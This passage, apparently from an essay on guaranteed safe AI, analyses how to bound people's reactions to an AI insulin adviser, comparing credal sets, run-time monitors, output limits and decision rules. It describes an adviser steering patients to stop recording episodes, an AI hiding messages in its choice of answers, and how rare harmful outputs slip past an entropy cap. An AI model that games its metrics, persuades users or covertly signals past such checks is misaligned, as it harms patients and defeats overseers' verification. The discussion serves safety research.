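Infra-Bayesian theory handles this with the Nirvana trick. Modellers write a separate environment for each policy, which includes people's reactions to that policy. The environment gives an infinite reward if the AI ever does something the policy wouldn't do. A worst-case calculation uses the lowest reward, so environments written for policies that the AI will visibly depart from don't affect the result. The trick fails when people react to something the AI would do only in a situation that never arises, because a departure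 from the policy in that situation would never become visible.

A verifier that checks one given policy does not need the trick. It can use the set for that policy directly, which may be no harder than using a fixed set. Finding the best policy is much harder, because changing the adviser's message in one situation may change how patients behave in all the others, so the method of working backwards no longer applies in general. With 100 states and three actions, there are about 5 × 10^47 policies that choose one action per state, too many to check separately.

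Steering doesn't require a new type of set, but the existing sets must be correct where errors do the most harm. Say a policy-dependent set is correct for all but 100 of a million possible policies. A policy chosen at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being one of the exceptions. But an AI that searches all million for the best result may be very likely to choose one of the 100, if those policies influence people in ways the modellers didn't foresee. For example, an adviser that aims to minimise recorded episodes might find a phrasing that leads patients to stop recording their episodes.

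### Wider sets and new estimates

The simplest repair is to widen the fixed set until it includes every plausible reaction. In the insulin example, the set can be widened only a little, because the upper bound passes 2% once the set allows departures on more than about 35% of days. If it allows them every day, the bound is 5%.

Even that figure assumes a departure has the same consequences as before. The 0.05 limit on the risk after a departure came from patients who skipped meals or guessed their doses. If an AI persuades a patient to double every dose, the risk could be much higher. If departures happen on up to 60% of days and nothing is known about what follows them, the upper bound is about 0.60.

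Developers can instead estimate people's behaviour again after each deployment. But the certificate for a new version then depends on how people reacted to the old one, which is the mistake Lucas warned about. Developers can account for this by using the sensitivity ε to bound how much behaviour changes between versions. If the latest records show that patients depart on at most 30% of days, then after a change of size s in the adviser's settings they depart on at most a fraction 0.3 + εs of days. With ε = 0.75, the forecast could move by about 0.06 before the upper bound passed 2%. In the retraining example, a verifier using this rule would have allowed the first retraining, which left the upper bound just under 2%, and rejected the second.

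This repair is promising for small updates, but somebody has to justify an upper limit on ε for changes that nobody has tried yet. Xue and Sun give an example of how many deployments it can take to learn people's reactions. Suppose behaviour shifts in exact proportion to the model's settings, but the proportions are unknown. Each new version shows the response to only one combination of changes, so learning the proportions for an adviser with ten settings takes at least eleven versions. Real reactions are unlikely to be so regular, and a language model has billions of settings. Xue and Sun also point out that a map estimated for a whole population can be wrong for a minority within it.

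The guarantee from Perdomo and colleagues also requires many records when developers retrain on a sample rather than on the whole population. The number needed per round grows like (1/(εδ))^m, where δ is the accuracy they want and m is the number of quantities recorded for each person. With ε = 0.4, δ = 0.1 and m = 5, this is nearly ten million, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. Fewer might be enough in practice.

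A large reaction is at least easier for a run-time monitor to detect. The fixed set allows an average of at most 6 departures in 20 days, but a patient who departs on 60% of days will average 12, which is nearly three standard deviations higher. The monitor took months to detect a rise to 40%. But the monitor detects a reaction only after the patient has been exposed to the higher risk, and only if the patient's records are honest.

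### Limiting what the AI can convey

Another approach is to reduce the AI's opportunities to influence people. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes that the AI should prove that each solution it offers is correct and that it is the only correct one. The AI can then either give that answer or decline, so it controls at most one bit of information. This is meant to stop an AI from hiding messages in its choice between equally good solutions.

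Suppose an insulin adviser can recommend any dose from 0 to 20 units in steps of half a unit. If all 41 doses met the specification, its choice could convey up to 5.4 bits. With four doses a day, that adds up to about 7,800 bits a year. If the specification instead required the smallest dose that meets certain conditions, only one dose would be right, and the adviser could convey at most 1,460 bits a year by choosing whether to answer or decline.

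Proving that an answer is unique can be much harder than proving it correct, because the AI has to rule out every alternative. The specification must also be precise enough to allow only one answer, which is plausible for a dose but not for a conversation about why the patient keeps skipping breakfast.

Ammann's weaker alternative is to cap the entropy of the AI's choice, a measure of how much information the choice contains. Entropy is ordinarily defined as an average, so this cap is unsafe. For example, an AI could give a standard answer 99.9% of the time and otherwise pick one of a million harmful messages at random. The entropy of its choice would be only about 0.03 bits, far below a cap of one bit, but it would send a harmful message ten times as often as a limit of 1 in 10,000 would allow. Limiting the number of possible outputs would avoid this problem.

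Limiting the AI's output can make a policy-dependent set much easier to build. If the AI can choose between only two messages, researchers can study how people react to each. A 20-bit output allows over a million possible messages, and testing them all on people is hardly feasible.

Results from Hackenburg and colleagues somewhat support the idea that limits reduce influence. The researchers capped an AI's messages at about the length and speed of the debaters' own, so they averaged 51 words instead of nearly 300. The AI's advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching fell from 4.1 points to zero. But even with the cap, the AI was as persuasive as those debaters, who moved people's opinions by 9.7 points.

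Limits on the AI's outputs also don't stop people from adapting to it in ordinary ways. Patients can grow careless with an adviser that always gives the one correct dose, and drivers may cut in front of a car because it behaves so predictably. Output limits therefore defend against steering by the AI, but developers would still need a policy-dependent credal set to cover other changes in behaviour.

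### Can anyone over-approximate human psychology?

Ammann writes that guaranteed safe AI is aimed partly at systems that may be unsafe for people to talk to directly, because the systems could model and exploit human psychology. One commenter under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, who had done part of a PhD in program synthesis, strongly expected the approach to fail for such systems. The commenter asked how anyone would produce "a sound overapproximation of human psychology", or write a specification that rules out exploiting it. If these AIs were to be used only where correctness and uniqueness can be proved, the commenter wanted an estimate of how much economically valuable work they could still do.

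Another commenter tried to answer from the post. The over-approximation would be to assume that people are psychologically safe from any attack that uses fewer than N bits of information. If each use of the AI conveys at most one bit, people may use it up to N times. The commenter listed several complications. The time or energy that the AI takes to answer could carry extra information, so the limit would have to include it. A thousand bits in a minute are probably more dangerous than a thousand over a year, so different periods need different limits. Drugs and disease also affect the mind, and would need separate proofs. The commenter conceded that nobody knows a good value for N, and suggested using the first few bits to find out how many more would be safe.

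This is the right kind of answer, since N would limit persuasion the way a top walking speed limits a pedestrian's reachable set. But while people have measured how fast humans can run, there is no comparable measurement for N, and the persuasion experiments suggest that it can't be very large. The AI with capped messages sent about six per conversation, or some 330 words. English text carries very roughly one bit per letter, so about 1,600 bits were enough to shift opinions as much as a coached debater could. The insulin adviser with unique answers would control a similar number of bits in just over a year, although yes-or-no signals are presumably less persuasive than prose.

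Counting bits also doesn't account for what the bits mean. One bit is enough to tell a patient whether to go to hospital, and a wrong answer could be fatal. A proof that the answer is correct would prevent that harm, but it requires a specification for every question people may ask. Until somebody can justify a value for N, developers can bound the harm from persuasion only by limiting what a persuaded person can do, for example with a pump that has a fixed maximum dose.

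## Can a wide bound still support a decision about safety?

Capping a pump's dose limits the harm a persuaded patient can do, but the upper bound may still exceed a strict limit. Critics expect this to happen so often that a verifier would have to reject nearly everything an AI proposes. Dalrymple, writing as davidad in *All of davidad's Comments + Replies*, shares some of this worry and calls an AI system that does nothing "the most likely failure mode" of his approach. He thinks some ambitious tasks could avoid it, such as building robots that install solar panels without hurting animals or permanently changing existing structures. These robots would talk to people only through a highly structured script, so the task would exclude open conversation, which is the hardest part to model.

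### Must the model be as clever as the AI?

In a 2024 forum thread about the paper by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, one commenter argued that a conservative world model gains very little, because most of the work is in building a model that predicts the world even reasonably well. The commenter gave the example of an AI that writes code, some of which might exploit a zero-day, a flaw that the makers of the attacked software don't know about. If the world model can't tell such code from safe code, the verifier has to reject both, and nobody can run anything the AI writes. If the model can tell them apart, it probably has to be nearly as intelligent as the AI.

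Joar Skalse, the paper's second author, replied that the model needs to predict only the quantities that matter to the specification, and only for the outputs the AI may produce. Engineers can prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given size without modelling the earth's climate. Cryptographers can prove a protocol unbreakable, under some assumptions, without predicting the people who use it. He thought proving a property such as "the AI will never copy itself to an external computer" might not need a very detailed model either.

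The critic was not persuaded, arguing that predicting the quantities in a specification may be as hard as predicting everything, because anything can influence them. As an analogy, the critic said that a program that predicts only scientific papers in lower case would be no easier to build than one that predicts all text.

A safety proof needs only a bound on people's behavior, so the model doesn't have to predict what they will do. Whether a patient skips a meal tonight may depend on a late train or a quarrel. A credal set that assumes the patient skips meals on at most 30% of days can be sound without predicting either event, as long as that limit holds whatever the reason for skipping. Influences that nobody can predict make the bound wider, but they don't require the model to be as intelligent as the AI.

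The code example also omits the case where the verifier approves only some of the safe code. Suppose an AI writes 1,000 programs, ten of which contain an exploit. A model that can't distinguish any of them has to reject all 1,000, while a perfect one would approve 990. A cruder check might approve only programs that provably never touch the network or the operating system. If 300 programs pass, the check rejects 690 safe ones, but it blocks the exploits without having to recognise them. The proof must also cover whatever keeps the programs isolated, since an attacker would look for a flaw there.

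The critic accepted that checks of this kind improve safety, but thought the important question was whether a new world model would let people verify anything that conventional tools can't. Skalse suggested a detailed computational model of the human body, which could show whether a given chemical is harmful to swallow. It would need abilities that are "narrow but deep", unlike those of a general language model. Nobody has such a model. Singh and colleagues' proof about blood sugar, the best of those described earlier, tracks only three quantities, and its upper limit failed in a more detailed simulator.

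Skalse's most useful example for people is a game of chess. Developers who want to know that a chess program can't lose within a given number of moves could hire strong players to try to beat it, but the players might overlook a winning strategy. The developers could instead learn a model of the rules, which is much easier than learning to play well, and prove the claim relative to that model. The proof would cover even unpredictable opponents, because it allows them every legal move. But no rule book limits what a patient can say to an adviser. Skalse wrote that a world model might have to include human behaviour, "though it would probably be better if this can be avoided".

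So the critic's argument is weak where a simple feature separates many safe outputs from all the dangerous ones, as a maximum dose does for insulin. It is strong for conversation, because a kind message and a manipulative one can have the same length and much the same words, and telling them apart would take a detailed model of people.

The critic also asked how an AI could act at all if it had to be cautious over a million models. Skalse answered that many models can make the same prediction about what matters. If somebody picks a building at random, any particular floor plan may have a probability below one in a million, yet the building almost certainly has a roof. A Bayesian can conclude this by averaging over the plans. The lower probability from a credal set is instead the minimum over its members, so it is zero if even one member describes a building with no roof. The example therefore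 supports discarding implausible members more than it supports taking the worst case over all of them.

### Are informative and sound bounds feasible?

A commenter under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* found it "risible" to claim that non-vacuous sound over-approximations are feasible. The commenter also complained that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when asked whether the approach can work, but about the urgent need to make advanced AI safe when asked why it matters. The commenter acknowledged that these were often different advocates, but still called the agenda "vaporware" and wanted to see a demonstration.

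Ammann's post does not reply directly to that comment, but it addresses part of it. She argues that critics wrongly treat complete certainty and mere estimates as the only options. For example, a proof might establish that a temperature has at most a 1% chance of exceeding a threshold during the system's whole operation. She accepts that each application may be narrow. But if the method for producing them is general, many narrow applications could together provide broad coverage, and securing power grids and software would reduce the damage any hostile AI could do.

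This reply removes the apparent contradiction, because protecting a grid against advanced AI is different from proving that an advanced AI is safe to talk to. But accepting it means giving up the larger claim, since a proof about a grid controller is no evidence that anyone can bound what a chatbot does to its users.

The blood sugar proof gives an informative bound that is sound relative to its own model of the body, but nobody has shown that the model over-approximates real patients. The disc of positions that a pedestrian can reach comes closer to being both sound and informative, since people's top speed is well established and the bound is informative whenever the robot can stay outside the disc. The commenter has not yet been proved wrong about decisions and beliefs, but the general claim that such bounds are infeasible is too strong.

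Another commenter thought the label "vaporware" was unfair because the paper was less than a year old and several funded projects had only just begun. That defence gets weaker with time. Dalrymple gave an earlier version of his plan only about a 30% chance of working in time, and said he would love humanity to have a more feasible plan.

A different objection is that the systems a verifier accepts as safe may still be useless or undesirable. In a reply to davidad, Joe Collman considered a limit of less than one catastrophe per millennium. He doubted that most ways of meeting it would be desirable, because a specification leaves out many things that people value. He also suspected that if some simple property must be reduced to an extreme before safety is guaranteed, the system will do nothing useful. For instance, an insulin adviser that recommends no insulin would never cause low blood sugar,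 but it would kill many of its users. The specification therefore needs a lower limit on benefit as well as an upper limit on harm, and a wide credal set makes both harder to prove.

### How far can the set grow?

Developers can also begin with the limit and work out how much uncertainty it tolerates. In the insulin example, take the highest risks for days of following the advice and days of departing from it, 0.004 and 0.05. If patients depart on a share d of days, the daily probability of a severe episode is

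0.004 × (1 − d) + 0.05 × d = 0.004 + 0.046 × d

This stays at or below 2% as long as d is no more than 0.016/0.046, or about 35%, so nobody has to defend 30% as the exact end of the range. The doctors only have to decide whether patients might depart on more than 35% of days, which may be much easier. If a patient's true rate were 35% and the days were independent, the chance of seeing 15 or fewer departures in 100 days would be below 1 in 10,000.

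The tolerable share depends heavily on the other ranges:

| Highest risk on a day of departing | Largest share of departures under a 2% limit |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 100% |
| 0.03 | 62% |
| 0.05 | 35% |
| 0.1 | 17% |
| 0.3 | 5% |
| 1 (nothing known) | 1.6% |

Developers can use a table like this to decide what to study next. If they could show that a departure never carries a risk above 2%, they would not need to know how often patients depart. The table also shows that the margin is thin. If patients depart on 30% of days, the risk on those days can rise only from 5% to about 5.7% before the bound passes the limit.

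The margin is even smaller for behavior the model doesn't cover. Suppose that the model fails completely on a share ε of days, when harm may be certain, and that the original upper bound of 0.0178 holds on the rest. The limit is then met only if ε is at most about 0.0022, or one day in 446. A single figure for how wrong the model can be would hide the difference in margin between a patient who skips more meals and a patient who does something nobody imagined.

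Developers can compare designs in the same way. A gentler adviser might recommend doses that fit the patient's meals less well but do less damage when the patient doesn't follow the advice. Suppose its highest risk is 0.008 on days when the patient follows the advice and 0.03 on days when the patient departs from it. If patients depart on 10% of days, the original adviser is safer, with a risk of 0.0086 against 0.0102. But the gentler one stays within the 2% limit until patients depart on about 55% of days. A developer who is unsure how patients will react might prefer it for that reason. Yakov Ben-Haim's info-gap theory is a method of decision-making built around this preference for the option that can tolerate the largest error.

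Knowing the tolerable set doesn't establish that patients' true behaviour lies inside it. The 35% figure gives a guarantee only when somebody justifies the claim that patients who use the adviser depart less often than that. A run-time monitor can check whether a patient has crossed the threshold, but slowly. After a year of daily records, a departure rate of 35% is only about two standard deviations above a rate of 30%.

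### Comparing the AI with doing nothing

Some wide bounds come from dangers that the AI barely affects. Suppose a patient's chance of an episode this year without any adviser could be anywhere from 1% to 20%, and an adviser adds exactly 0.1 percentage points. With the adviser, the chance is between 1.1% and 20.1%. The adviser fails a limit of 2%, or even 20%, because some patients are already at high risk.

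A fairer question is how much the adviser adds. If the verifier receives only the two intervals, it has to allow for the lowest risk without the adviser and the highest with it, so the difference could be as large as

0.201 − 0.01 = 0.191

The true difference is 0.001 for every value of θ. The verifier can recover it by using the same unknown θ in both calculations, so that θ cancels out even if it is very large. Similarly, two choices in Liell-Cock and Staton's language are given the same name when they have the same answer.

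Someone still has to show that the adviser adds only 0.001. A randomised trial can estimate the average difference without anyone knowing each patient's θ, but measuring a small difference takes a very large trial. If about 10% of patients have an episode, measuring the difference to within roughly 0.001 requires about 720,000 patients in each group.

The meaning of "doing nothing" can change too. Before deployment, it means that a nurse advises the patient. A year later, the nurse's clinic may have closed and the patient may have forgotten how to set a dose, so switching the adviser off would be dangerous. Even a poor adviser would then look better than doing nothing, because it had made its patients dependent on it. Developers can avoid this by always using a world that never had the adviser as the baseline, although that world becomes harder to observe every year.

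### Harm that would not otherwise have happened

The sample specification in Dalrymple's thesis is stricter than a limit on the difference, because it counts the harm an AI newly causes without subtracting the harm it prevents. An adviser that prevents 1,000 episodes among 10,000 patients and causes two would pass any limit on the difference but fail this specification, because two in 10,000 is twice the permitted probability.

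Let p₀ be one patient's probability of harm without the adviser and p₁ the probability with it. Write q for the probability of harm with the adviser and none without it. These facts alone imply

max { 0, p₁ − p₀ } ≤ q ≤ min { p₁, 1 − p₀ }

The inequalities are a case of the Fréchet bounds. Jin Tian and Judea Pearl studied them in 2000 as bounds on probabilities of causation. In the example with θ, the lower bound is always 0.001 and the upper bound reaches 0.201, so the interval can still be wide when both calculations use the same θ. Sharing θ fixes the difference between the two probabilities, but q depends on which patients suffer harm in each case.

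With θ = 0.2, several different stories fit the same two probabilities:

| How the outcomes are related | Harm the adviser causes | Harm the adviser prevents |
|---|---|---|
| It prevents nothing | 0.001 | 0 |
| The two outcomes are independent | 0.161 | 0.160 |
| It prevents all the original harm | 0.201 | 0.2 |

The thesis's formula runs the world model twice with the same random draw, once with the AI and once without, but this doesn't settle the matter because the modeller decides how the draw produces the outcome. Suppose the draw is a number between 0 and 1, and a patient without the adviser has an episode when it is below 0.2. In one model, a patient with the adviser has an episode when the number is below 0.201, so q is 0.001. In another, a patient with the adviser has an episode when the number is above 0.799, so q is 0.201. The two models predict the same results for every possible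 trial. A sound credal set would have to contain both, unless somebody knows enough about the mechanism to exclude one.

Tian and Pearl showed that records of who chose the adviser can sometimes narrow the range, because patients' choices may be related to how they would respond. If the patients who choose it are no different from the rest, the records don't narrow the range any further than a trial does.

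The verifier can still decide in this example, because even the lower bound of 0.001 is ten times the limit of 1 in 10,000. The adviser therefore fails under every model in the set. If the adviser made no difference to the total, the bounds would run from 0 to 0.2 and the verifier could not decide. For the two probabilities alone to show that the adviser passes, p₁ would have to be below 1 in 10,000, unless harm without the adviser was almost certain. A test that compares the AI with doing nothing would then be no easier to pass than one that applies the limit to p₁ directly.

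Developers might avoid this problem by restricting what the adviser can do. Suppose it can only lower the dose on a standard schedule, never raise it. If less insulin never causes low blood sugar, and the patient behaves the same with or without the adviser, then any episode with the adviser would also have happened without it. The probability in the specification is then zero, and no trial is necessary. Developers would still have to defend both assumptions, particularly the second, because a patient who trusts the adviser may start skipping meals. Too little insulin is also dangerous in other ways, so the specification would have to limit those harms separately.

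The sample specification is harder to meet across a whole population because it counts harm to anyone. Suppose ten people in a city are hurt on the roads each day, and an AI that schedules deliveries shifts the traffic by a few seconds. Ten people may still get hurt each day, but they will probably be different people. The AI would then violate the specification almost every day without changing the total. Wei Dai raised a similar difficulty with Dalrymple's earlier plan. He argued that everything an AI does to reach its goals has butterfly effects on the future, and he couldn't see how a rule would permit those effects while forbidding the AI to influence people with propaganda.

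Ammann's revision of Dalrymple's thesis keeps an upper bound on harm "relative to a do-nothing counterfactual". Her wording could mean either a limit on the difference in harm between acting and doing nothing, or a limit on the harm an AI newly causes. A limit on the difference is far easier to verify, but it lets an AI harm some people as long as it protects at least as many others. Whoever chooses the formula is therefore making an ethical decision about which limit a society should accept.

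### Other rules for choosing

A worst-case limit is only one way to act on a credal set. Suppose a health service has to choose between the original adviser, the gentler one and a nurse who gives each patient one fixed injection a day. The injection suits the patient's meals less well, but it leaves the patient nothing to depart from, so the daily risk is 0.016 whatever the patient's habits. With either adviser, patients may depart on anything from 5% to 60% of days:

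| Option | Risk at 5% departures | Risk at 60% departures | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original adviser | 0.0063 | 0.0316 | 0.0156 |
| Gentler adviser | 0.0091 | 0.0212 | 0.0052 |
| Nurse | 0.0160 | 0.0160 | 0.0097 |

The worst-case rule picks the option with the smallest upper probability of harm, which is the nurse. But if patients turn out to be careful, the original adviser would carry less than half as much risk as the nurse.

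Minimax regret takes such missed opportunities into account. An option's regret under one distribution is its expected loss minus the expected loss of the best option under the same distribution. The rule selects the option whose largest regret is smallest. Here it selects the gentler adviser, whose expected loss is never more than 0.0052 above that of the best option.

But its upper probability of harm is 0.0212, above the 2% limit. Minimax regret limits how much worse the service does than the best available option, so if every option is dangerous, the one it chooses may be very dangerous too. The regret bounds for infra-Bayesian learners have the same weakness.

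The rule's result can also change when somebody adds an option that nobody would choose. Suppose a fourth option, a strong injection, carries a 2% risk on days when the patient takes it and none on days when the patient skips it. At 60% departures its risk is 0.008, which raises the gentler adviser's largest regret to 0.0132. The nurse's stays at 0.0097. The service should therefore switch from the gentler adviser to the nurse, even though the rule does not select the strong injection, whose largest regret is 0.0127. A developer could manipulate a safety certificate that depended on the rejected alternatives by adding options until the rule selected its product.

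The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a more permissive rule, E-admissibility, which allows any option that has the smallest expected loss under at least one distribution in the set. The original adviser is best if patients depart on fewer than about 17% of days, the gentler adviser between 17% and 36%, and the nurse above that, so all three are admissible. The rule is useful for ruling out options, but it doesn't choose among the rest, and Levi added a further test that compares their worst outcomes.

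E-admissibility gives almost no protection against harm, because an option needs only one favourable distribution to pass. It therefore permits the original adviser, which has an upper probability of 0.0316. A safety proof, by contrast, blocks an option if even one distribution is unfavourable. As the set gets wider, fewer options pass the safety proof, while the number of E-admissible options usually grows. A developer who defended a product as admissible could therefore benefit from knowing less about it.

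As a compromise, Bengio and colleagues search for "cautious but plausible" hypotheses and ignore theories with too little support from the records. This gives tighter bounds, but the guarantee then depends on the prior and on the true theory being on the list of candidates.

The service can also apply the worst-case limit first and one of the other rules second. Suppose better evidence shows that patients depart on at most 50% of days. The original adviser's upper probability is then 0.027, so the 2% limit excludes it. The gentler adviser, at 0.019, and the nurse, at 0.016, both pass. Minimax regret then selects the gentler adviser, whose largest regret is 0.003, compared with 0.0069 for the nurse. This order keeps the guarantee because the more permissive rule chooses only among options that already meet the limit. It also makes manipulation harder if the service calculates regret only over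 the options that passed.

With a limit of 1%, no option passes, not even the nurse. The service can decline to deploy an optional product. But patients who depend on insulin, such as people with type 1 diabetes, need it every day, so for them the service has to choose an option that breaks the limit. Comparing the options then matters more than the limit.
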